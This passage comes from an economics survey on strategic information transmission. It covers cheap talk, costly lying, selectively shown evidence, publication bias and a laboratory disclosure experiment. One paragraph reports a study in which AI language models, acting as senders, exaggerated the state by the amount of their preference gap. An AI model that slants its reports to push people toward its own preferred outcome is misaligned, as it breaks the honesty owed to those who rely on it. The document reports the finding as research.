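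Three equal ranges would give the investor more information, but the analyst wouldn't report them honestly. The investor would respond to the lowest range with 0.167 and to the middle one with 0.5. If the growth rate is 0.3, which is in the lowest range, the analyst wants a response of 0.35. Since 0.5 is closer to that than 0.167 is, she would claim the middle range.

Growth that is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length ℓ has a variance of ℓ²/12. The investor's loss V is the average of these variances, weighted by the length of each range:

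| Number of ranges | Lengths | Investor's loss (V) | Analyst's loss (V + Δ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

All three rows are equilibria. In the first row, she says nothing useful and he ignores her. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria have this form for much more general preferences and beliefs. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* without changing the theorem.

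### What the two models have in common

The investor is right on average, as with true figures, because he takes the midpoint of the range and his errors above and below cancel.

The analyst's loss is therefore V + Δ² again, so before she learns the growth rate she wants V to be as small as possible, just as he does. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides then prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges.

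This agreement may end once she knows the growth rate. If the rate is 0.45, she wants him to choose 0.5. With three ranges she has to say "moderate", and he chooses 0.3. If he ignored her altogether, he would choose 0.5, as she wants.

### How the loss changes as interests converge

When Δ is small, the investor's loss from cheap talk is close to Δ/3, or WΔ/3 if growth could lie anywhere in an interval W points wide. Halving Δ therefore roughly halves his loss. The loss has no jumps, because each new range starts with a length of zero. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, derives an approximation for small Δ that doesn't rely on a uniform state.

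Selected examples behave differently from cheap talk. The next table compares cheap talk about a growth rate that could lie anywhere in a 10-point range with the exact case from earlier. In that case, the analyst shows one of 99 true figures, each with uniform noise of up to one point either way.

| Preference gap (Δ) | Ranges she can name | Loss from cheap talk | Loss from one selected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
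| 1 | 2 | 3.08 | 0.00039 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.00039 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 0.067 | 0.00039 |
| 0.005 | 32 | 0.017 | 0.00030 |
| 0.0004 | 112 | 0.0013 | 0.00021 |

Cutting the gap from 1 to 0.02 removes about 98 per cent of the loss from cheap talk, but it removes none of the loss from selection, because the analyst shows her highest figure in both cases.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe full revelation in their model as a knife-edge case, in contrast with cheap talk. Cheap talk can't reveal the state exactly either unless Δ is zero, but a small gap guarantees a loss that is small compared with the loss from saying nothing. With selected examples, a gap that is small in absolute terms can still be large compared with the spacing of the figures, and then the analyst selects as a zealot would.

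The selected figure is nevertheless far more useful in every row of the table. Cheap talk would become more useful only at a gap of about 0.00006, or six cents on the investment. A true figure also works when the investor has no idea what growth might be. His loss from it is V however wide the range of possible growth rates, whereas his loss from cheap talk grows without limit as W increases. This is because cheap talk can only narrow down what he already believes, while a true figure depends on the actual growth rate.

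Random noise also has different effects in the two settings. With selected examples, the investor's loss comes from noise. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies cheap talk in which messages sometimes go astray and the receiver gets a random one instead. In the uniform case, a little of this error improves cheap talk at almost every gap between the sender's and receiver's preferences.

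Suppose growth lies between 0 and 1 and Δ is 0.25, which is too large for any useful cheap talk. Now suppose one message in ten is garbled. The analyst says "strong" if growth is above one sixth, and otherwise picks a word at random from a very long list of others. When the investor hears one of those other words, growth may be low or the message may have been garbled, so he acts on 0.25. Without errors he would act on 0.083, which is too low for the analyst to keep to this rule. The errors therefore make her willing to report bad news, and his loss falls from 0.083 with no useful talk to 0.0625.

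### When exaggeration is costly

A third kind of sender can name any number but pays for lying, perhaps through fines, effort or discomfort. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study this case when the state has no upper limit. In their quadratic example, the analyst's loss from claiming y is

(a − θ − Δ)² + c(y − θ)²

where a is the investor's action and c measures how much lying costs her.

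Suppose he expects her to add a fixed amount s to the truth, and therefore subtracts s. If she adds slightly more, his action moves towards her ideal, and the first part of her loss falls at a rate of 2Δ per point. The cost of lying rises at a rate of 2cs per point. She has no reason to change her claim when these are equal, so

s = Δ / c

With Δ = 1 and c = 0.4, the sender adds 2.5 percentage points to every growth rate. If growth is 2 per cent, she says 4.5, and the receiver subtracts 2.5 and learns the exact rate, so his loss is zero.

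The shift by itself destroys no information, however large it is. If c falls to 0.01, she exaggerates by 100 points and he still recovers the truth. But if lying carried no penalty, she could convey only a range containing the truth. Kartik and colleagues show that this holds even when the state has no upper limit.

Cheap lies turn out to be expensive for the sender. In equilibrium she pays c(Δ/c)², which is Δ²/c, for exaggeration that doesn't fool him. This is 2.5 when c is 0.4 and 100 when c is 0.01. She can't save the money by telling the truth, because he would subtract the shift anyway. (If growth has a lower limit, she tells the truth there and exaggerates more as growth rises, approaching Δ/c.)

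### What selection adds

With Δ = 1, the highest of 100 figures with normal noise is also about 2.5 points above the state. The investor makes the same correction as with a costly lie, but his loss is now 0.18.

The receiver loses the 0.18 because the highest figure in the sender's pool is sometimes 2 points above the state and sometimes 3, whereas a sender who inflates a claim adds the same amount every time.

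In both cases, a penalty of 2Δ for each extra point has to keep her from going further than he expects. For a liar, the penalty is the lying cost, which falls only on her. For a sender who selects, it is extra scatter in the figure she shows, which hurts the investor as much as it hurts her. The next table compares the three cases for Δ = 1. Growth is limited to a 10-point range in the first row and has no limits in the other two.

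| What the analyst can do | What limits her exaggeration | Investor's loss | Analyst's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say anything at no cost | Nothing, so he believes only ranges | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Say anything, at a lying cost of c = 0.4 | The rising cost of a bigger lie | 0 | 3.5 |
| Show one of 100 true figures | Scatter in the upper tail | 0.18 | 1.18 |

The investor would rather hear lies that the analyst is penalized for telling than see truthful evidence she has selected. The analyst prefers selecting, because she loses 2.5 by exaggerating and only 0.18 by selecting.

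This ranking assumes that the investor knows the shift. Kartik and colleagues also consider a case in which lying carries no penalty and a fraction α of the audience believes every claim literally. If the sender cares about the average response, she inflates her claims by Δ/α. With Δ = 1 and one naive investor in ten, she adds 10 points. Nine investors subtract the 10 points and the tenth acts on a growth rate 10 points too high, so the average investment is exactly what she wanted. A naive investor who saw the highest of 100 true figures would overestimate growth by only about 2.5 points.

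Kartik and colleagues use this result to argue for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. If every client were sophisticated, the bank's bias would only reduce its credibility, so it would want to separate the two without being told to. With naive clients, the bank profits from the bias and may need to be forced to separate them.

### Limits on the inflated report

If the scale has a top, the receiver can't invert every inflated claim. Kartik studies a state between 0 and 1. A sender in a low state can claim a higher one, but senders near the top run out of higher states to claim. Low states are still fully revealed through inflated reports, while high states bunch on the highest messages. A high lying cost keeps reports close to the truth, and a low one leads to extreme inflation and a lot of bunching. As the cost shrinks to zero, the outcome can approach only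 the cheap-talk equilibrium with the most ranges, which is another reason to compare selection with that equilibrium.

Some senders exaggerate in a way the receiver can undo, even though their reports are not an equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had AI language models play the sender in the cheap-talk game, telling each one the state, the gap and the payoffs. The models mostly announced the state plus the gap. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, their messages scored 0.82 at a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. A receiver who had learned the pattern could subtract the gap, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Their reports are not an equilibrium because they could have done better against that receiver by adding more than the gap.

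To recover the state exactly, the receiver also needs the literal truth to be a precise measure of it. In *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), the sender faces a penalty for departing from a literal report that measures the state with noise, as when a job applicant's grades imperfectly reflect her ability. Suppose ability and the noise in the grades both have a variance of 1. If the only penalty is for lying, she adds a fixed amount to her grades, and the employer subtracts it. His remaining uncertainty about her ability has a variance of 0.5, which comes entirely from the noise in the grades and doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

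Bertomeu and Cheynel then add a penalty for deception, meaning the distance between what the employer believes after the report and what the applicant knows. She now adjusts her report to offset some of the noise in her grades. With a weight of 1 on each penalty, his variance falls to 0.28 and her average exaggeration is 0.62. If the weight on lying falls to 0.01, his variance drops to about 0.0001 and her average exaggeration rises to 99. Penalizing lies more heavily would make her reports less inflated but also less informative.

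## What if the receiver does not know how strongly the evidence was selected?

An investor who doesn't know how the analyst picked her figure can still subtract the average slant. The error that remains is the difference between the average slant and the one she actually applied, and it can make her figure less useful than one picked at random.

### One figure or the best of a hundred

Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, and the analyst wants the largest possible investment, so she always shows her highest figure. The investor starts with no idea of the growth rate and thinks the analyst is equally likely to hold 1 figure or 100. If she holds 1, the selection shift β is 0 and the variance V is 1. If she holds 100, β is 2.51 and V is 0.18.

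When he subtracts b, his loss with either pool is V + (β − b)², as when he knew the pool size but got the correction wrong. Averaged over the two pools, this is smallest when b is the average β, which is 1.25. His loss is then

average of V + variance of β = 0.59 + 1.57 = 2.16

Statisticians call this split the *law of total variance*. The first term is his average loss if he knew the pool size each time, and the second is the extra loss from not knowing it. With a single figure picked at random, his average loss would have been only 1. His correction is right on average but wrong by 1.25 every time, because the true shift is either 0 or 2.51.

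The next table varies the chance that the analyst holds 100 figures rather than one.

| Chance that she holds 100 figures | Amount he subtracts (b) | His loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.26 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 2.51 | 0.18 |

A 10 per cent chance of heavy selection raises the receiver's loss by about half, although heavy selection would help him if he were sure of it. The sender's figure is more useful to him than a random one only once he is about 87 per cent sure that she picked it from 100.

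Smaller doubts about the pool size raise his loss much less, because β grows slowly with n. If he thinks the analyst holds either 50 figures or 200, the shifts are 2.25 and 2.75, and his loss is about 0.25, compared with 0.19 if he knew which. He needs to know roughly how many figures she has, and above all whether she had more than one to choose from.

Some prior knowledge of growth helps the receiver, because an implausibly high figure then suggests a large pool. Suppose he has the bell-curve prior from the earlier example, with mean 0 and variance 1, and again thinks pool sizes of 1 and 100 equally likely. The best of 100 figures is rarely as low as 0, so a figure of 0 is probably the analyst's only one, and his estimate is about −0.2. A figure of 2 probably comes from the large pool, and his estimate is about −0.1. Raising the figure by two points therefore raises his estimate by only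 about a tenth of a point. His loss is about 0.62, compared with 0.50 for a random figure and 1 for no figure.

In a 2017 draft of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues isolate the effect of uncertainty by using Gumbel noise. With this noise, a receiver who knows the pool size does exactly as well with the selected example as with a random one. If he doesn't know whether the sender chose from n examples or from n + 1, he does worse than if he knew. When the noise has variance 1, uncertainty between pools of 1 and 2 raises his loss from 1 to 1.07, and uncertainty between 1 and 100 raises it to 4.2.

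The same draft considers a receiver who doesn't suspect selection. Suppose a regulator thinks a treatment is equally likely to have an effect of 0 or 2, and regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With standard normal noise, she approves when the result is above 1, and a random result gives her false approvals 16 per cent of the time and false rejections 16 per cent of the time. If the company shows her the better of two results without telling her, false approvals rise to 29 per cent and false rejections fall to 2.5 per cent, so the two rates have the same sum as before. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the sum stays exactly the same whenever the noise is symmetric and the receiver starts out indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If the regulator is more worried about false approvals, and so uses a threshold of 2, the hidden selection helps her. False approvals rise from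 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, but false rejections fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Hidden selection from a large pool hurts her, however. With the threshold at 1 and the best of ten results, she would approve a useless treatment 82 per cent of the time.

### Unknown motives

The investor may know how many figures the analyst has but not what she wants. Suppose she holds 100 figures with normal noise and knows the growth rate. She is equally likely to want him to invest Δ more or Δ less than he would choose, and he can't tell which.

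His best correction is zero, because her two possible slants cancel on average. When he knew which way she leaned, he subtracted a slant and she aimed further out to make up for it, so her target ended up far from the true rate. Now he subtracts nothing, so she aims only Δ above or below the true rate and usually finds a figure there. His loss is about Δ² plus a very small variance. This is less than his loss when he knows which way she leans if Δ is small, and more if Δ is large. At Δ = 0.03 his loss is 0.0012, about a twelfth of what it is when he knows. At Δ = 1 it is about 1.0, compared with 0.18 when he knows.

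Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) study a manager who sees her firm's earnings and publishes a report, which she may bias. As Nguyen (2015) explains in *Reporting Bias*, the market cannot perfectly undo the bias because it doesn't observe the manager's objective.

In a simple version, earnings θ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The manager gains g for every point on the share price, and only she knows g. She may want a high price because she is about to sell shares, or a low one because she is about to buy. Exaggerating by s points lowers her payoff by s²/2. If investors raise the price by w for each point she reports, her best exaggeration is s = gw.

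Investors can subtract the average exaggeration. They can't subtract the part that comes from this manager's particular g, so to them it is noise with variance w²σ², where σ² is the variance of g. If g also follows a bell curve, the best weight to put on the report is

w = 1 / (1 + w²σ²)

The next table solves this for managers whose g averages 2.

| Variance of the manager's motive (σ²) | Weight on the report (w) | Average exaggeration | Investors' loss |
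|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

When investors know the manager's motive, she exaggerates most, but they lose no information. The less sure they are of it, the more they discount her report and the less she gains from inflating it, so the report becomes both less exaggerated and less informative. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) describes the reverse case, in which investors learn more about a manager's incentives, prices react more strongly to her report, and she therefore biases it more. A small average bias is therefore poor evidence that a report is informative.

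When the receiver knew the preference gap, a smaller penalty for lying led to more exaggeration but left him fully informed. When he does not know the gap, a smaller penalty leaves him less informed. If the penalty is halved and σ² is 1, the weight he puts on the report falls from 0.68 to 0.50 and his loss rises from 0.32 to 0.50. More generally, Fischer and Verrecchia find that reports carry less information when the penalty for biasing them is smaller and when investors know less about the manager's objective.

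### Silence that may be innocent

The receiver may also be unsure whether the sender has any evidence. In the earlier certificate example, every seller except the worst disclosed because buyers knew that every seller had a certificate. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2024) credits Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing how much depends on that knowledge. In their model, the sender has evidence only with some probability, and she discloses it only if it is good enough.

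Suppose grades are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and 10 of every 100 sellers have no certificate and can't prove it. Sellers with grades below some threshold t stay silent. A seller exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so buyers must value a silent seller at t. Of every 100 sellers, 10 are silent because they have no certificate, with an average quality of 5, and 9t are silent because their grade is below t, with an average of t/2. This gives

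t = (10 × 5 + 9t × t/2) / (10 + 9t)

and the solution is t = 2.4. Buyers treat every silent seller as a 2.4. Someone hiding a grade of 1 gains 1.4 points, and someone with no certificate loses 2.6 on average. About a third of the silent sellers have nothing to hide. If only 1 seller in 100 lacked a certificate, the threshold would fall to 0.9, and at zero the unraveling would be complete.

The receiver's doubt can also persist no matter how much the sender discloses. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it seeks outside investors. The manager then shows investors her trading record. They don't know when trading began, so she can leave out the early weeks, though not weeks in the middle. However long a record she shows, the full record may be longer and have a bad start.

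Jiang finds that managers sometimes include weak early results that they could have cut. Suppose the fund's weekly returns were low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks contain two more high returns than low ones, and so do the last four. The two records would be equally impressive at face value, but the manager shows at least the last four weeks. A manager with only two weeks of trading could have shown the shorter record but not the longer one, so the longer record is more convincing.

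### Trimming a dataset to look like a better one

Gao studies senders with very large datasets, such as companies seeking drug approval. The sender may show all her data, without the limit k, and the dataset is so large that chance hardly affects it. Gao assumes the receiver doesn't know the dataset's size. If he did, he would notice any missing records and learn the state exactly.

One of Gao's examples concerns a sender who wants to prove that her rain-forecasting algorithm is good. Each record is one forecast and what the weather then did. The mix of records depends on the algorithm's quality:

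| Record | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% |
| Forecast rain, it rained | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% |
| Forecast dry, it rained | 10% | 10% |

A sender with a bad algorithm and 900 records has 360 correct dry forecasts. She can delete 60 correct rain forecasts, 210 false alarms and 30 missed showers, which leaves 600 records in the same proportions as a good algorithm's. Correct dry forecasts set the limit because they make up 40% of her records but 60% of a good algorithm's, so she needs 60/40, or 1.5, times as many records to imitate any good dataset.

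Gao calls the result an *imitation equilibrium*. A sender with a good algorithm submits all her data, while a sender with a bad one trims hers until it looks like a good sender's complete dataset. Suppose the receiver thinks good and bad algorithms are equally likely. He also thinks the sender could hold up to 1,000 records, with 500 most likely and the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 0 and 1,000. His beliefs are then as follows.

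| Records submitted, in the good proportions | Records a bad sender needs | Belief that the algorithm is good |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 450 | 31% |
| 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 500 | 750 | 57% |
| 600 | 900 | 73% |
| 700 | 1,050 | 100% |

An honest sender with a good algorithm and 300 records shows all of them, and the receiver becomes less confident in her than he was before. A sender with a bad algorithm and 900 records raises his confidence in her to 73 per cent. To convince the receiver, a sender has to show enough records, which she can do with either a good algorithm or a large number of records from a bad one.

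When there are more than two possible qualities, senders of middling quality fall into three groups. Those with the most data trim it to look like higher-quality senders. Those with an intermediate amount show everything, and the receiver believes them because no lower-quality sender has enough data to imitate them. Those with little data also show everything, but the receiver suspects that they trimmed it.

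More data isn't always more persuasive. If the receiver thinks datasets cluster around 250 and 750 records and are almost never close to 500, they will conclude that 500 good-looking records are almost certainly what remains of a bad set of 750. So a sender who could submit 500 would rather submit about 333. In equilibrium, senders in this range hold back some records, until every size in the range is equally convincing.

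An outsider who saw only the submitted datasets could not detect any of this, because each has the same proportions as a complete dataset. The outsider would need some independent idea of how much data the senders should have. Gao also proves that the senders' gains and losses vanish as the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data approaches zero, and that a receiver who expects larger datasets is more sceptical of any given one.

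### Estimating the selection from published results

A reader who sees many selected results may be able to infer how strongly they were selected. Andrews and Kasy (2019) do this for scientific journals in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*. In their model, each study produces an estimate equal to the true effect plus normal noise. Its *z-statistic* is the estimate divided by its standard error, the typical size of its noise. A result is conventionally *significant* when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A study with statistic z is published with probability p(z), which reflects the combined choices of researchers, referees and editors.

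Measuring effects in standard errors, the likelihood of a published z when the true effect is θ is

p(z) · f(z − θ) / (average of p at θ)

where f is the normal density. This is selection by a fixed standard, like the cutoff rule earlier, so the reader doesn't need to know how many studies went unpublished. He doesn't even need the actual probabilities. If every study were half as likely to appear, p would halve in both the numerator and the denominator, so only relative probabilities matter.

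Andrews and Kasy find these relative probabilities in two ways. The first uses replications, in which a team repeats a published experiment and reports the outcome whatever it is. If the original and the repeat are equally precise and nobody selected the originals, a significant original with an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If journals print insignificant results a tenth as often as significant ones, the first pattern will be ten times as common as the second. Their method also allows for repeats that are larger than the originals.

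A low replication rate alone would not prove selection. Andrews and Kasy point out that if the true effects were all zero, only 2.5 per cent of significant results would replicate even without selection. The imbalance between the two patterns identifies p.

The second way uses *meta-studies*, which are collections of published studies on one topic. It assumes that precise and imprecise studies measure similar effects on average, so estimates from imprecise studies should look like those from precise studies with extra noise added. If the small, statistically insignificant estimates that imprecise studies should produce are missing, journals or researchers have filtered them out.

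Once p is known, the corrected estimate is the true effect at which half of all published results would fall below the observed one. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the true effect at which 2.5 per cent of published results would fall above the observed one, and the upper end is the true effect at which 2.5 per cent would fall below it. The table applies this correction to their illustrative case, in which journals publish every significant result and a tenth of the others.

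| Published estimate | Corrected estimate | Usual 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.96 to 2.96 | −0.85 to 2.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.6 to 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.54 to 4.46 | −0.2 to 4.35 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.04 to 6.96 | 2.98 to 6.96 |

The corrected interval is narrower than the usual one for small estimates, wider for moderate ones and almost unchanged from about 5 upwards. A published insignificant result is strong evidence against a large effect, because a large effect would usually have produced a significant result, which was far more likely to be published. A published estimate of 2.5 could come from a sizeable effect or from a lucky study of a tiny one, so the interval extends below zero. An estimate of 5 is very unlikely to come from a tiny effect, even with luck and selection, so its interval barely changes.

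Andrews and Kasy first apply the method to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had replicated. They estimate that insignificant results were 2.9 per cent as likely to be published as significant ones. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but it is far from 100 per cent. The meta-study method, which does not use the replications, gives 3.8 per cent. After the correction, 12 of the 18 intervals include zero, compared with 2 before.

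In data from 73 psychology experiments, results that were not significant at the 10 per cent level were about 1 per cent as likely to be published as results significant at the 5 per cent level. Correcting for this selection reduced the number of confidence intervals that excluded zero from 62 to 28. Selection was milder in research on the minimum wage, where insignificant results were about 30 per cent as likely to be published as significant findings that it reduces employment. There, the correction reduced the average estimated effect from 0.041 to 0.018.

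These corrections treat p as known. Andrews and Kasy show in their online appendix how to widen the intervals to allow for error in estimating it. They also show that a reader needs no correction if every study tests a different treatment and he knows how effects are distributed across all the treatments that researchers study, published or not. Publication depends only on the result, which he has already seen, so learning that it was published adds nothing. But if all the studies measure the same effect, that effect influences which results reach him, and he has to use the corrected likelihood. The investor has to use it too, because all of the analyst's figures come from the same economy.

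The method can't repair badly designed studies, and its basic form assumes that researchers don't adjust their results to get them published, a practice known as *p-hacking*. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) add p-hacking to the model. They find that repeating a whole experiment and picking among the results always makes the bias in published estimates worse. Small adjustments, such as dropping a few outliers, make the bias worse when selection is weak but reduce it when selection is strong.

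To see the second result, suppose the true effect is zero and journals print only results above 1.96. Without p-hacking, published results average 2.34. If researchers p-hack by pushing every result between 1.5 and 1.96 up to exactly 1.96, the published average falls to 2.10, because the pushed results exaggerate the effect by less than the results that passed 1.96 by chance. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have cut the bias by as much as 54 per cent in research on behavioural nudges, and that it raised the bias by 27 per cent in research on development aid and growth. They call this evidence suggestive, since it depends on assumptions about the distribution of true effects.

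Readers can use the corrected thresholds, but Andrews and Kasy warn journals against adopting them. Researchers would start selecting results that pass the new thresholds, which would soon be as unreliable as the old ones.

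## Do people correct for selection in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people discount selected evidence, but less than they should, even when they know exactly how many examples the sender had to choose from. In the most detailed test, by Farina and colleagues, receivers made two-thirds to four-fifths of the optimal correction. Most senders picked the most favourable evidence, as the theory predicts, but a minority refused to mislead, which made the evidence more informative than in equilibrium.

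### Two urns and four letters

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. In their game, the state is the colour of an urn, which is equally likely to be red or yellow. The examples are balls in the urn marked A, B, C or D, the four grades of evidence mentioned earlier. A red urn has 45 per cent As, 25 per cent Bs, 20 per cent Cs and 10 per cent Ds, and a yellow urn has the same percentages in reverse order. The sender sees the urn's colour and n balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver up to k of them. The receiver then estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the urn is red.

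The sender earns 100 points multiplied by the receiver's guess, whatever the colour, so she always wants him to guess high. The receiver wins 100 points or nothing, and his chance of winning is highest if he reports what he believes. The students earned $30.51 on average, including $10 for turning up.

Each student played one role in one of six versions of the game for 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The versions differed in how many balls the sender could show (1 or 3) and how many she held (only that many, 10 or 50). Everyone knew both numbers. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour, all the balls the sender had held, the balls she had shown and the receiver's guess. The analysis covers the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

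### What the senders showed

Senders who were allowed to show all their balls (n = k) hid more of them than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, receivers treat a missing ball as a D, so a sender gains nothing by hiding a better one. If every sender hid all her Ds and nothing else, senders would show 78 per cent of the permitted number of balls when k = 1 and 73 per cent when k = 3. They showed 66 and 63 per cent. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from showed at least 95 per cent of the permitted number.

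Farina and colleagues measured how favourable the messages were by scoring an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or a missing ball as 1. Balls shown at random would average 2.5. When k = 1, the average score rose from 2.31 with one ball to 3.63 with ten and 3.61 with fifty, against predictions of 2.57, 3.83 and 4.00. When k = 3, it rose from 2.27 to 3.24 and 3.54, against predictions of 2.52, 3.52 and 3.98. The senders selected heavily, though a little less than they could have. In the last 15 rounds, 24 per cent of them chose the most favourable evidence every time, and 56 per cent did so at least 80 per cent of the time.

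### Senders who would not mislead

Farina and colleagues measured how far each sender's messages fell short of the best she could have sent, separately for red and yellow urns, and then sorted the senders into three groups. In every version of the game, the largest group played almost exactly as the theory predicts. A smaller group, whom they call *deception averse*, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. This group made up 9 per cent of senders when each could show three of ten balls, and 17 per cent when each could show three of fifty.

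None of these senders could have lied, since every ball was real. But a sender with a yellow urn and 50 balls will usually have three As, and showing them would suggest that the urn is red. The deception-averse senders refused to do this and earned less as a result. When n = 50 and k = 3, they earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the largest group. When n = 10, they earned 32, compared with 60. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because a confused sender would also choose badly when the urn was red. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the analyst asks for, so the researchers repeated it with two and four groups and with other measures of behaviour, and found a similar minority each time.

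A few such senders can make a message much more informative. If n = 50 and k = 1, nearly every sender has an A to show, and if they all show it, the receiver learns almost nothing from an A. If one sender in five instead shows a D whenever the urn is yellow, a D proves that the urn is yellow, and an A raises the chance of red to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56 per cent. The correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess rises from about zero to 0.33.

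The next table gives this correlation, the measure of informativeness, for each version of the game. It lists the predicted value, the value for an ideal receiver who knows how the senders in his version behaved, and the value for the students' guesses. The predictions use the urns and balls the students drew, so they differ slightly from the theoretical values given earlier.

| Balls shown (k) | Pool size (n) | Predicted | Ideal receiver facing the actual senders | Actual receivers |
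|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The informativeness of the senders' messages changed with the size of the pool in the predicted directions. With three balls shown, it rose when the pool grew from 3 to 10 and fell sharply when the pool grew to 50. With one ball shown, it fell each time the pool grew, although the drop from 1 to 10 was not statistically significant. The largest departure from the theory was with one ball shown from a pool of 50, where informativeness was 0.38 and the prediction was 0.06.

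Senders in earlier disclosure experiments generally revealed less than the theory predicts, while senders in cheap-talk experiments revealed more. Farina and colleagues point out that the theory predicts full disclosure in the standard disclosure game, so senders there can't reveal more than predicted. In their own game, where even an honest sender can't prove the state, some senders hid bad balls and others held back misleadingly good ones.

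### How far the receivers discounted

With n = k = 1, an A should raise the receiver's belief that the urn is red to 45/(45 + 10), or 0.82, and the students' average guess after an A was also 0.82. With n = 50, a sender with a yellow urn has at least one A 99.5 per cent of the time. If every sender shows an A whenever she has one, the right guess is 0.50, because an A is about equally likely to come from either urn. The students' average guess was 0.64. That is 18 percentage points lower than with n = 1, but in equilibrium it would be 32 points lower.

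That comparison is unfair to the receivers because the senders they faced weren't playing the equilibrium strategy. Some senders wouldn't show an A from a yellow urn, so an A was somewhat stronger evidence of a red urn than the theory implies. The *empirical optimal guess* allows for this, because it is the share of urns that were red among those for which senders sent a given message. For a single A with n = 50, the regression that Farina and colleagues fit to these optimal guesses gives about 0.55. This benchmark tests only whether receivers understood the senders they faced, whereas the equilibrium benchmark tests the whole theory.

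The next table shows how much less the receivers trusted a message of the same grade when the pool was larger, and how much less they should have trusted it given how the senders actually played. Both are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Balls shown (k) | Change in pool size (n) | Receivers' discount | Optimal discount | Share of the optimal discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
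| 1 | 1 to 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 3 to 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 to 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

The receivers also reacted too weakly to the quality of the message. For each one-grade improvement in the message, they raised their guess by 15 points instead of the optimal 19 when k = 1, and by 27 points instead of 33 when k = 3. Their guesses were therefore furthest above the optimum when the message was poor.

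The receivers made a similar mistake about the number of balls shown. Three balls chosen from ten are less heavily selected than one ball chosen from ten, so the receivers should have trusted a three-ball message about 18 points more than a one-ball message of the same grade. They trusted it 8 points more. With a pool of 50, the difference should have been very small, and it was.

### Mistakes about silence and mistakes about selection

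The receivers guessed too high in all six versions, by 5 to 12 points on average. They were most accurate when the sender had shown everything she held, which left nothing to correct for. They then guessed about 5 points too high with one ball and about 3 points too low with three, and the second error was small enough to be chance. When the sender could only hide evidence and showed nothing, they guessed 10 points too high with one ball and 15 with three. When she had selected from a larger pool, they guessed 5 to 12 points too high.

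The two kinds of mistake were therefore similar in size, but receivers faced selected evidence much more often than hidden evidence. Evidence was hidden in about a third of cases when n = k, while nearly every message was selected when n was 10 or 50. Farina and colleagues conclude that selection distorts receivers' decisions more in total than concealment does.

They explain both mistakes by adding one assumption to the model, that a fixed share of receivers is naive about both selection and silence and the others reason correctly.

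Some of the average guesses fit well with a mix of one-third naive receivers and two-thirds sophisticated ones, who know the senders' habits. After an A with n = 50, a naive receiver guesses 0.82 and a sophisticated one guesses about 0.55. The mix would average 0.64, which matches the students' average guess. After silence with n = 1, a naive receiver stays at 0.50, while a sophisticated one assumes that the hidden ball was a D and guesses 0.18. The mix would average about 11 points too high, and the observed error was 10 points.

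These mistakes cancelled some of the potential benefit of selection. When senders showed three balls and the pool grew from 3 to 10, an ideal receiver facing these senders would have gained, but the students' own informativeness rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, which could be chance. When senders showed three balls from a pool of 50, the students did worse than the theory predicts, even though the senders told them more than it predicts.

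### Simulating a rule against hiding

Governments often respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory. Farina and colleagues estimated that requiring senders to show exactly k balls would barely matter with a pool of 10 or 50, because these senders hid almost nothing.

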